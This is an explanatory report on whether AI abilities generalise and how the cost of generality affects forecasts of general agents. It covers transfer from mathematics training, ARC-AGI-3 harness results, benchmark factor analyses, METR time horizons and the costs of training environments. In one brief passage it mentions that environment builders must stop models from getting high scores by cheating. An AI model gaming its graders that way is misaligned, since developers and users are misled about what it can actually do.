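| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
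| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

Qwen gained an average of about 12 points on the four mathematics tests, and Gemma gained about 2. On the other 14 tests, they gained an average of 3.4 and 0.9 points, mostly because of one test, CoQA. Without CoQA, the average changes were +0.5 and −1.1 points. Mathematics training therefore had almost no net effect on other fields, but some individual test scores rose or fell by 5 to 10 points, and the two models' scores often moved in opposite directions on the same test.

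The CoQA gains may come from a change in the form of the model's answers rather than from transfer of reasoning. A model that can solve competition problems but scores 12% on questions about a passage in front of it is probably giving answers in a form that the scoring penalises. The gain on the planning test ACPBench may have the same explanation. Huan and colleagues measured a rise from 10.7% to 65.4%, but Cheng and colleagues' starting score for the same base model was 54.3%. CoQA also accounts for almost nine tenths of the positive transfer to "non-reasoning" tasks that Huan and colleagues report, because their index averages percentage gains, which gives great weight to tests with low starting scores.

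Training on programming can also improve mathematics. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, it scored 30.2% instead of 23.6% on CodeContests and 46.2% instead of 33.1% on AIME 2024. Tool use and instruction following fell slightly further. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry across six fields. Mathematics, programming and science improved with training in other fields, whereas logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly with training of their own. Training on a mixture of all six worked well, with little sign of interference.

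The likely reason is that base models have already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so further training in a related field can bring out skills they already have. Cheng and colleagues looked for evidence of this by collecting 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions before its mathematics training, and another 16 after. The average number of different methods Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Only 12.7% of the later answers used a method missing from the earlier 16, and some of those methods might have appeared in a larger sample of answers from before the training.

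Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes which methods a model tends to use. They prove that, in an idealised version of the process, training keeps the methods that worked on the most similar training problems and suppresses the rest. The model's performance on a new task improves if the task needs a surviving method and declines if it needs a suppressed one. On this account, a developer can't predict transfer from the training score alone, and a laboratory that wants a model with many skills has to test for losses in all of them.

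### Games without instructions

In 2026, language models were given a test much like AdA's, called ARC-AGI-3. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that people can solve all of the games.

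Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the release in March 2026, 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's launch paper as revised in April. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes information between a model and a game.

The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses use identical model weights. The Standard harness discards the model's hidden reasoning between requests and carries forward only the notes the model wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the model's input.

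| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made little difference. Astra could evidently work out nearly all of the games, and much of its lower score in the Standard harness came from losing track of its own work. OpenAI had noticed the same problem with its previous model, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports how preserving reasoning and condensing conversations affected GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with Strands' own harness, but the figure has not been independently confirmed.

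The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing models, because ARC Prize gives them all the same interface. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The 99.9% is better evidence of whether Astra can learn a new game at all, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games, unlike the procedure that engineers wrote for o1-ioi, and people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness, where deciding what to write down is part of the task.

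Astra took unusually good notes in the Standard harness, inventing a compact shorthand for positions, controls and planned moves. In a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze game, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. It was building a world model of each game, as expected from Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents with many goals.

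It is less clear how far this skill extends. The official games were new to Astra, but the format had been public for five months, and a lab could have trained a model on thousands of similar games. If Astra was trained that way, its result would resemble AdA's, which showed rapid learning within a familiar kind of world. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

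### Do models generalise worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who practises for 100 and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first.

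Sutskever suspects that laboratories unintentionally make this worse by basing their reinforcement learning environments partly on the tests they want to do well on. If skill carries over poorly, the result is a model with excellent test scores that still fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. Patel suggested looking for a way for models to learn from one environment and improve in another, instead of adding more environments. The cost of training skill by skill is also central to his view of timelines. Sutskever later clarified that larger models would keep improving but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

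Among the studies above, Cheng and colleagues' results support his view most strongly. After 200 rounds of training, each with 8,192 attempted solutions, Qwen was much better at mathematics but, on average, hardly better at other tasks. It also became worse at following instructions, which would not normally happen to a student who spent a year on mathematics. But these models are small by current standards, and larger ones may transfer more of what they learn.

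Astra's efficiency is the strongest evidence against his view. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could finish the games.

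That result counts only the experience a player gains during the game, while Sutskever's complaint also covers what comes before it. He points out that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data yet avoids mistakes that models make. Astra may have needed far more preparation than any human player to learn so quickly. For a forecaster, that matters much more if each new kind of work needs its own preparation than if one round serves for every later task.

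## Do AI abilities rise together or one field at a time?

Models that are good at one test tend to be good at others, and their scores have mostly risen together. But two abilities can improve at the same rate and still reach the level a job requires years apart, and a few abilities have hardly improved at all. An agent that does a whole job needs every ability the job requires, so it can't arrive before the slowest of them. If AI systems could write software and draft letters well by 2027 but couldn't operate a screen reliably until 2031, a general office agent would arrive in 2031 at the earliest, even if combining specialists lost no performance and took no extra computation.

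### Principal component analysis

Researchers often measure how closely abilities move together using principal component analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences between models. In this invented example, four models take three tests, each with an average score of 50.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Screen use | First component | Second component |
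|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 | −41 | −14 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 | −17 | 28 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 60 | 6 | −14 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 | 52 | 0 |

The method subtracts each test's average, then weights the tests so that their weighted sum, the first component, varies as much as possible between models. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would always increase the variation.) The best weights here are 0.64 for mathematics and 0.54 for each of the others. Model D is 30 points above average on every test, so its first component is about 52. The first component accounts for 78% of the variation in the table. The second, which must be uncorrelated with the first, is programming minus screen use and accounts for another 20%.

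A large first component means that a model's overall level predicts most of its scores, but there may still be tasks that none of the models can do. If all four models scored zero on a fourth test, that test would add no variation, and the first component would still account for 78%. The result also depends on which models are in the table. If it included only B and C, higher programming scores would go with lower screen-use scores.

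### What the studies found

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 base models from 21 families (sets of models of different sizes with similar training). The eight tests covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflected programming.

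Within each family, a model's components $S$ rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its training computation $C$:

$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f$$

The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between model families because some families get more ability from the same computation. Ruan and colleagues also used data from weaker models to accurately predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on ordinary tests. These models are old now, but at the time general progress seems to have improved agent skills too.

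Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a weaker common factor in newer data. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) starts with 39 tests, then keeps only tests created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It doesn't report how many models remained. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and all its listed weights were positive and fairly similar.

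The second component gave positive weights to tests of agents and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant when compared with random data, but it is more believable because it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on programming agents.

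Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the common factor has been shrinking. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those since September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. This is weak evidence of a real change, because the earlier group contained eight models and the later group four. With only four models, the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random, and usually much more. Many recent models also score near the maximum on these tests, so the remaining differences may be mostly noise.

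### One number for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index goes further than principal component analysis, because it assumes from the start that one number describes each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. The predicted score of model $m$ on test $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

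Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ controls how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. With $\alpha_b = 2$, a model one unit above the test's difficulty should score 88%. Fitting all the known scores at once gives the best-fitting values, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests, less than a fifth of the possible model-test pairs.

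The formula ranks the models in the same order on every test, because a higher $C_m$ always gives a higher predicted score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't keep the same order on every test, but they use the assumption because it is simple and predicts most scores fairly well. For tests with more than 40 scores, the formula explained about 81% of the variation on average. Claude models did better than it predicted at repairing software and worse on a test that uses images.

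Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern with separate indexes for the two fields, although the shortfall in mathematics may be narrowing. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method rescales each index to match the general one. The indexes therefore can't show whether the fields are improving at the same rate.

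The choice of tests also affects the index. Ho and colleagues note that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one test into two similar halves would roughly double that test's influence. Epoch AI warns that a specialist can score low even if it is excellent in its own field. The index is therefore a reasonable summary of progress on the sort of tests developers run, but forecasters can't use it to tell when the slowest ability will be good enough.

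### Time horizons in different fields

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, measures ability in units of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, timed by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It isn't how long the model can work unattended. If $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$ and $h$ is the horizon, METR's model is

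$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{\beta \log_2(h/t)}$$

The slope $\beta$ averages about 0.6 on METR's software tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on about 35% of four-hour tasks and about 80% of 24-minute tasks.

How long a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI, even within software. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

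METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared fields by applying a similar method to nine existing tests and to separate data on Tesla's self-driving software.

| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and computer programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
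| Tesla self-driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

A time horizon is not a meaningful measure for video because longer videos were hardly more difficult for the models. In every field where METR could fit a trend, progress was at least roughly exponential.

Two abilities can improve at the same rate and still be years apart, as the computer-use result shows. If time horizons in two fields both double every four months, a 50-fold gap puts one field about 23 months behind the other, since 50 is between five and six doublings. METR likewise puts computer use about two years behind. A principal component analysis of models from several years could find the two abilities almost perfectly correlated, but an agent that needed both would still arrive about two years after the first ability was ready. Self-driving keeps falling further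 behind, because a time horizon that doubles every 20 months loses ground to one that doubles every four months by a factor of about five each year.

These estimates are rough, especially for computer use. For OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer programs from images of the screen, METR had only overall scores, so it used the value of $\beta$ from software. OSWorld's developers found that 75% of the failures they examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. If one faulty component caused most of the failures, computer use could have caught up quickly once somebody fixed it.

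METR (2026) has since updated its software estimates using a larger set of tasks, and again found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with faster growth in recent years. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the tasks had become too easy for the best models. The current gap between software and computer use is unclear, because *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) still cites the 2025 figures for computer use.

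Growth can also differ between abilities of the same model. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. These horizons doubled every 373 days, about half as fast as METR's horizons for agents with full tool use. The two studies used different tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the rapid growth in agents probably depends partly on written reasoning, and would probably be slower in work that requires an immediate response.

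### Abilities that lag

Average scores hide most of the unevenness across AI abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues used a standard theory from psychology to divide human intelligence into ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
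| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled, but the scores for three of the ten abilities didn't change. Both models scored zero for storing new memories, which includes remembering a correction from an earlier conversation. A principal component analysis of these two models wouldn't show this failure, because both models have the same score.

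Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. By their account, a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would still be badly impaired. The comparison may be too strict, because an agent can sometimes substitute one ability for another. Developers already give models long inputs to make up for poor memory, and GPT-6 Astra's own notes helped it learn new games. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such substitutes exist but think they won't be enough for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. When general agents arrive therefore depends partly on how well they can work around missing abilities.

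The equal weights are also a choice, and both models are well out of date. Newer evidence still shows uneven abilities. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described general-purpose systems as "jagged", saying that they made mistakes that derailed long projects and couldn't do basic housework through a robot. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and reported that AI systems struggled to improve with experience. Astra has since done well on unfamiliar games, so this weakness may already be smaller.

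### Why scores might rise together

A shared ability would explain the correlations most simply. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" possibility, in which anything that improves the underlying ability raises scores on every test. Early language models gave it some support, because training on web text let them overtake specialised systems on many language tasks at once. The results of Ruan and colleagues also support it, because they studied base models, where the common factor couldn't have come from separate post-training in each field. But web text contains mathematics, code and general knowledge, so training on more of it could improve all three without a shared ability.

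Epoch AI describes a "contingent" possibility, in which abilities are separate and developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and its Claude models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product, which is weak evidence for this possibility. Developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries is better evidence, though those environments might also produce broad improvement. The experiments in which mathematics training hardly changed average performance in other fields also fit the contingent view.

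Release dates can also produce a common factor. If two unrelated abilities both improve every year, newer models will be better at both, and the scores will correlate. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different tests, and 0.68 even between tests from different categories, but it warns that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations. Comparing models released around the same time, with similar training computation, would be more informative. Krakauer's groups partly do this, but they are too small to settle the question.

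The tests may make progress look more even than it is. METR points out that tasks that are easy to run and score are convenient for testing, but also easy for developers to train on. Management and nursing are two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, and METR's tests cover hardly any of their main skills. Self-driving had the slowest growth in METR's comparison, and it was the only field whose data didn't come from this kind of convenient test. This is only one case, but it's a good reason not to assume that AI is improving as quickly in untested fields.

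The evidence seems to favour a mixture, in which broad pretraining raises many text-based skills at once and further progress depends more on what developers choose to train. For forecasters, this distinction matters most for the abilities that lag. These should improve without much special effort if they draw on the same underlying ability as programming. Otherwise, somebody has to pay for each one and find a way to produce training data for it. Epoch AI thinks developers could keep every score rising through such separate efforts for as long as investment continues to grow. METR had too few fields with short time horizons to tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate, so the trend in software alone is a poor basis for predicting when AI will gain the last ability a general agent needs.

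## By how much would the cost of generality delay a general-purpose agent?

If a generalist differs from a specialist only in needing more computation, the delay is probably short. If computation keeps growing at recent rates, a generalist that needed ten times as much would arrive less than a year later. Building training environments for thousands of kinds of work could take much longer, and so could waiting for the last ability the agent needs. But those two delays would also hold up a complete set of specialists, so neither comes strictly from putting everything in one model.

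### Turning extra computation into years

Suppose a developer can just afford to train a specialist today, using an amount $C$ of effective computation. Effective computation is computing power multiplied by an efficiency factor, which rises as better algorithms and data reduce the computing power needed for the same result. If it grows $g$-fold a year, the developer will have $C g^t$ after $t$ years. A generalist that needs $k$ times as much becomes affordable when $g^t = k$, so the delay in years is

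$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

With $k = 10$ and $g = 15$, the delay is 2.30/2.71, or about 0.85 years. Because the delay is proportional to the logarithm of $k$, a generalist that needs 100 times as much computation is delayed only twice as long as one that needs ten times as much. The values of $k$ in the table are invented, but the growth rates cover the range of published estimates.

| Compute multiple $k$ | $g = 5$ | $g = 15$ | $g = 50$ | $g = 300$ |
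|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 years | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.1 years |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |

### How fast effective computation grows

The 15-fold rate combines fivefold growth in computing power with threefold growth in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the fivefold figure for training frontier language models since 2020. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for that figure is 4 to 6.

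Efficiency is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists a 2024 estimate of 3-fold a year and a 6-fold estimate from Ho and colleagues, who compared models on a common scale of capability. The article's own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At 10-fold, $g$ would be about 50 instead of 15, and the delay for $k = 10$ would fall from ten months to seven.

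*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an even higher estimate. It measures how quickly the computing power needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Multiplying the 60× rate by fivefold growth in computing power gives $g = 300$. This could be the more relevant rate for a generalist that only has to match existing specialists. However, some of the measured fall may come from distillation, and Epoch AI points out that such estimates typically leave out the computation used to train the teacher model.

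There are also reasons to expect slower growth. Training runs have used more computing power partly because they have become 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer, computing power would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and the largest training runs can't outpace the supply of chips forever. If computing power grew 2.5-fold and efficiency twofold, $g$ would be 5.

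Growth in computing power and growth in efficiency may also slow together. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared a modern transformer with an older kind of language network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when training took $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, but 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If many improvements work like this, part of the measured growth in efficiency comes from training on a larger scale, and slower growth in computing power would reduce that part too.

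Better data, including the synthetic data and training environments that developers buy or build for particular tasks, probably account for much of the rest. Anyone who forecasts that efficiency will keep rising is therefore already assuming that someone will keep doing this work.

### Which multiple to use

The choice of $k$ also matters. In Xiaomi's test with three specialists, distilling them into one model took roughly 1.2 times as much post-training computation as the three specialists together. If each specialist took the same amount, that is 3.6 times as much as one specialist. A laboratory that has just trained all three evidently has enough computation to do so, so the right multiple is 1.2, and at $g = 15$ the delay is about 25 days. If three companies had each used all the computation they could on one specialist, the multiple would be 3.6 and the delay almost six months.

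Many specialists cost far less than their developers could afford. Vakde's puzzle-solving network cost 67 cents to train, so a generalist that needed 100 times as much computation would cost $67, which developers could afford immediately. The formula gives the correct delay only for specialists that already cost as much as their developers can afford, and overstates it for the rest.

It can also understate the delay, because extra computation might not close the gap. Kim's shared model of 26 Atari games was about 16 times as large as a single-game model, and apparently still did worse than the specialists in some games. Developers may then need a better training method, as they did before PopArt, and the growth rate of computation doesn't help much to predict when someone will find one.

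### Paying for each new kind of work

An agent that learns by reinforcement needs a training environment to practise in. This might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks such as making a table of revenue by region and a grader that checks the result. If skill doesn't carry over from one kind of work to another, each new kind needs its own environment, and the cost rises with the number of kinds.

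For *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026), Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use reinforcement learning environments. Most of the prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, though very complex software tasks can cost $20,000. A copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, but it may support hundreds of tasks. Simpler copies are much cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts the price of a copied website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them.

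Prices per task may rise. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much computation a laboratory would soon spend training on one task. If each attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, 64 attempts cost $480, and using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. A developer who spends that much has little reason to save money by buying a badly made task, so Erdil and colleagues expected laboratories to pay a few thousand dollars per task by about August 2026. Their argument is sensible, but it calls for some caution because they sell environments.

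Total spending is already large. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. According to ForkLog, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. At that rate, its spending would grow about 52% a year, far more slowly than effective computation is growing.

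A worked example shows what the difference in growth rates means. Suppose that each kind of work needs a $300,000 copy of some software and 700 tasks at $1,000 each, or $1 million in all. The developer spends $1 billion in the first year, and the budget then grows 52% a year. The prices and budget are in line with the reports, but the number of tasks and the numbers of kinds of work are invented. If $N$ is the number of kinds, $c$ the cost of each, $B$ the first year's budget and $r$ its yearly growth factor, the time needed is

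$$T = \frac{\ln\!\left(1 + (r-1)\,Nc/B\right)}{\ln r}$$

| Kinds of work | Cost at first-year prices | Fixed budget | Growing budget | Growing budget, and prices halve yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10,000 | $10 billion | 10 years | 4.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 100,000 | $100 billion | 100 years | 9.5 years | 4.8 years |

With a growing budget, increasing the number of kinds of work from 10,000 to 100,000 adds about five years. A tenfold increase in the computation a generalist needs adds only about ten months at $g = 15$. So if an agent had to practise each kind of work separately, buying the environments would probably take much longer than waiting for enough computing power.

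The example may be too optimistic, because it assumes that developers can spend the money well. Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to growth. Experts are not especially hard to find, but somebody has to manage them and make sure that a model can't get a high score by cheating. Environments also go out of date as models improve, so a developer can't buy each one just once. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

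### What transfer and automation would change

Transfer reduces the number of environments a developer has to buy. If practice at one kind of work were enough for ten similar kinds, 100,000 kinds would need only 10,000 environments, and the time in the example would fall from 9.5 years to 4.4. The evidence for such transfer is mixed. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games quickly, but mathematics training barely changed smaller models' average performance in other fields.

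Chetan Rane of Scale AI, a training-data supplier, says in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that there is "proof that some amount of generalization happens" but also that there are "fundamental limitations". Scale AI earns money from building environments, so it benefits if laboratories think they need many. Still, the laboratories are willing to spend so much on environments that they probably don't expect a few to be enough.

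Automation would make each environment cheaper. If the price halved every year, as in the last column of the table, the time for 100,000 kinds would fall from 9.5 years to 4.8. DeepSeek has already used an AI agent to build environments, and ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* suggests that developers may eventually ask a model such as Astra to make an environment instead of buying one.

Cheap environments aren't always useful, though. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are too buggy to be worth training on, and Erdil and colleagues argue that automatically generated tasks tend to be less varied and give weaker feedback. If environments were half the price but an agent needed twice as many to learn the same skill, they would cost the same in total, and training would take twice as much computation.

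A developer who wanted 10,000 separate specialists would need the same environments and could reuse them to train the generalist. The cost of the environments therefore mainly affects when specialists arrive and adds little to the combination lag.

### Waiting for the last ability

Let $S_i$ be the date of the specialist for ability $i$, and $L$ the combination lag. A general agent that developers build by combining specialists then arrives at

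$$T_{\text{general}} = \max(S_1, S_2, \dots, S_n) + L$$

The latest of several dates can be much later than a typical one. Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that a job needs ten abilities, each with an average wait of five years. Suppose also that the waits are independent and exponentially distributed, so an ability that hasn't arrived yet has the same chance of arriving in the next month however long people have already waited.

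With all ten abilities still missing, the first arrives after an average of 5/10 years. Nine are then missing, so the next takes another 5/9 years on average, and so on until the last one takes a full five years by itself. The expected wait for all ten is

$$5\left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{2} + 1\right) \approx 14.6 \text{ years}$$

If the waits were perfectly correlated, all ten abilities would arrive together, after an average of five years. The chance of having all ten within five years would be 63%, compared with 1% if the waits were independent. A forecaster who knew the average wait for every ability could therefore still be wrong by almost ten years about the general agent, by misjudging how correlated the waits are.

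Real abilities are probably somewhere in between, since test scores mostly rise together but some abilities lag. If the example is changed so that each wait has two parts averaging 2.5 years, all ten abilities could share the first part, such as the time until a better base model appears, while the second part is independent for each. Any two waits then have a correlation of 0.5. The expected wait for all ten is about 9.8 years, made up of 2.5 years for the shared part and 7.3 years for the longest of the ten independent parts.

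The model exaggerates the wait if abilities improve steadily enough for people to predict when they will arrive. If each wait were equally likely to be any length from four to six years, the average would still be five, but the last of ten independent abilities would arrive after 5.8 years on average. The number of abilities is also partly the forecaster's choice. Dividing the same job into 100 independent abilities would raise the exponential estimate to 25.9 years, although the job would be no harder. Finer divisions should produce more closely related abilities, so a forecaster who uses them should also assume more correlation. The list should leave out any ability that an agent can work around.

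### When joint training brings the specialists forward

Training on many tasks can also make some specialists arrive sooner, so the dates $S_i$ are not fixed in advance. Suppose a mathematics specialist trained alone would be ready in three years and a screen-use specialist trained alone in eight. If training one model on both brought useful screen use forward to year five, the generalist would be ready three years before both separately trained specialists were available, and the combination lag would be −3 years.

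Michaud and colleagues saw this on a very small scale, in networks that learned a difficult task only alongside simpler ones. A forecaster who allows for both routes should use the earlier of two dates, one for combining finished specialists and one for joint training:

$$T_{\text{general}} = \min\!\left(\max_i S_i + L,\; J\right)$$

where $J$ is the date when a jointly trained model can do everything the job needs.

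The benefit may be smaller for today's language models than this example suggests, because specialists are already built on broadly trained base models. A forecast of when such a specialist will arrive already includes some of the help it gets from other fields, so choosing an earlier date to account for that help would count it twice. Robots may benefit more if developers still train them mostly on narrow data.

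### What the experiments can supply

Experiments can measure $k$ for particular tasks, and experiments on distilling specialists suggest it is small once a good base model exists. They don't measure the multiple for making the base model broad. Tests on held-out tasks can show whether an agent needs less practice at something new, but turning that into a number of environments would require a representative sample of real jobs.

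No experiment on existing agents can directly measure when missing abilities will arrive. Trends in past scores provide some evidence, but only for abilities that have good tests. The correlation between the arrival times of different abilities is just as uncertain, because abilities that have improved together so far may not keep doing so.

The uncertain inputs also affect the date most. At $g = 15$, a tenfold error in $k$ moves the arrival of a general agent by ten months, while changing the correlation from 0 to 0.5 in the ten-ability example moves it by almost five years. A better estimate of the combination lag would therefore do little to narrow this kind of forecast. If the lag is one month but the last necessary specialist takes 20 years, the general agent takes 20 years and one month, unless joint training produces one sooner. A short lag is a reason to expect general agents soon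 only if we already expect specialists in every necessary ability soon.

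## What do forecasters assume about generality?

Forecasters who give different dates for general-purpose AI are often forecasting different things. Some require one system that can do everything, while others accept any set of machines that can do the work between them. In one survey of AI researchers, asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the median forecast by 69 years. Forecasters who mean much the same thing still disagree, mostly about whether skill in one field carries over to others.

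### Reactions to Gato

When DeepMind announced Gato in May 2022, readers drew opposite conclusions from the same scores. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thought it showed that scale had solved another problem. Four years earlier, researchers had needed methods such as PopArt to get mediocre play from one network across the Atari games, whereas Gato's developers just trained one network on everything at once. Another commenter called the problem one of the last barriers to making AGI a matter of scale, and shortened their timelines somewhat. In an online discussion of Reed and colleagues' paper on Gato, someone concluded that anyone who can build specialists for hundreds of tasks can now combine them in a "pretty straightforward" way. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, called Gato "Sub-human-level AGI".

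Rohin Shah, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, was not surprised by Gato. A network of its size could set aside 100 million parameters for each of ten kinds of task. He thought that was more than enough for good performance, so fitting all the tasks into one network proved little. He would have been interested if Gato had done something that no existing specialist could, such as moving a robot along an arrow drawn on a photograph. He expected separate networks that use one another as tools to be far more useful economically. A machine-learning practitioner similarly complained that the paper offered a way to do familiar things equally well with an extra step.

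Gato mostly scored below the specialists, which supports Shah's view. But Gwern was arguing from the trend, and later language models did become general as they grew. One commenter gave 95% odds that nobody would build a Gato 100 times as large, because the training data would be too hard to produce. Developers have since built much larger general models, but they mostly started from web text rather than recordings of specialists performing each task.

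### What the Metaculus questions require

Soon after Gato's announcement, the median forecast for an AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, about a decade earlier than before. It's hard to say how much of that change Gato caused, because Google had announced PaLM, a much larger language model, only a month earlier.

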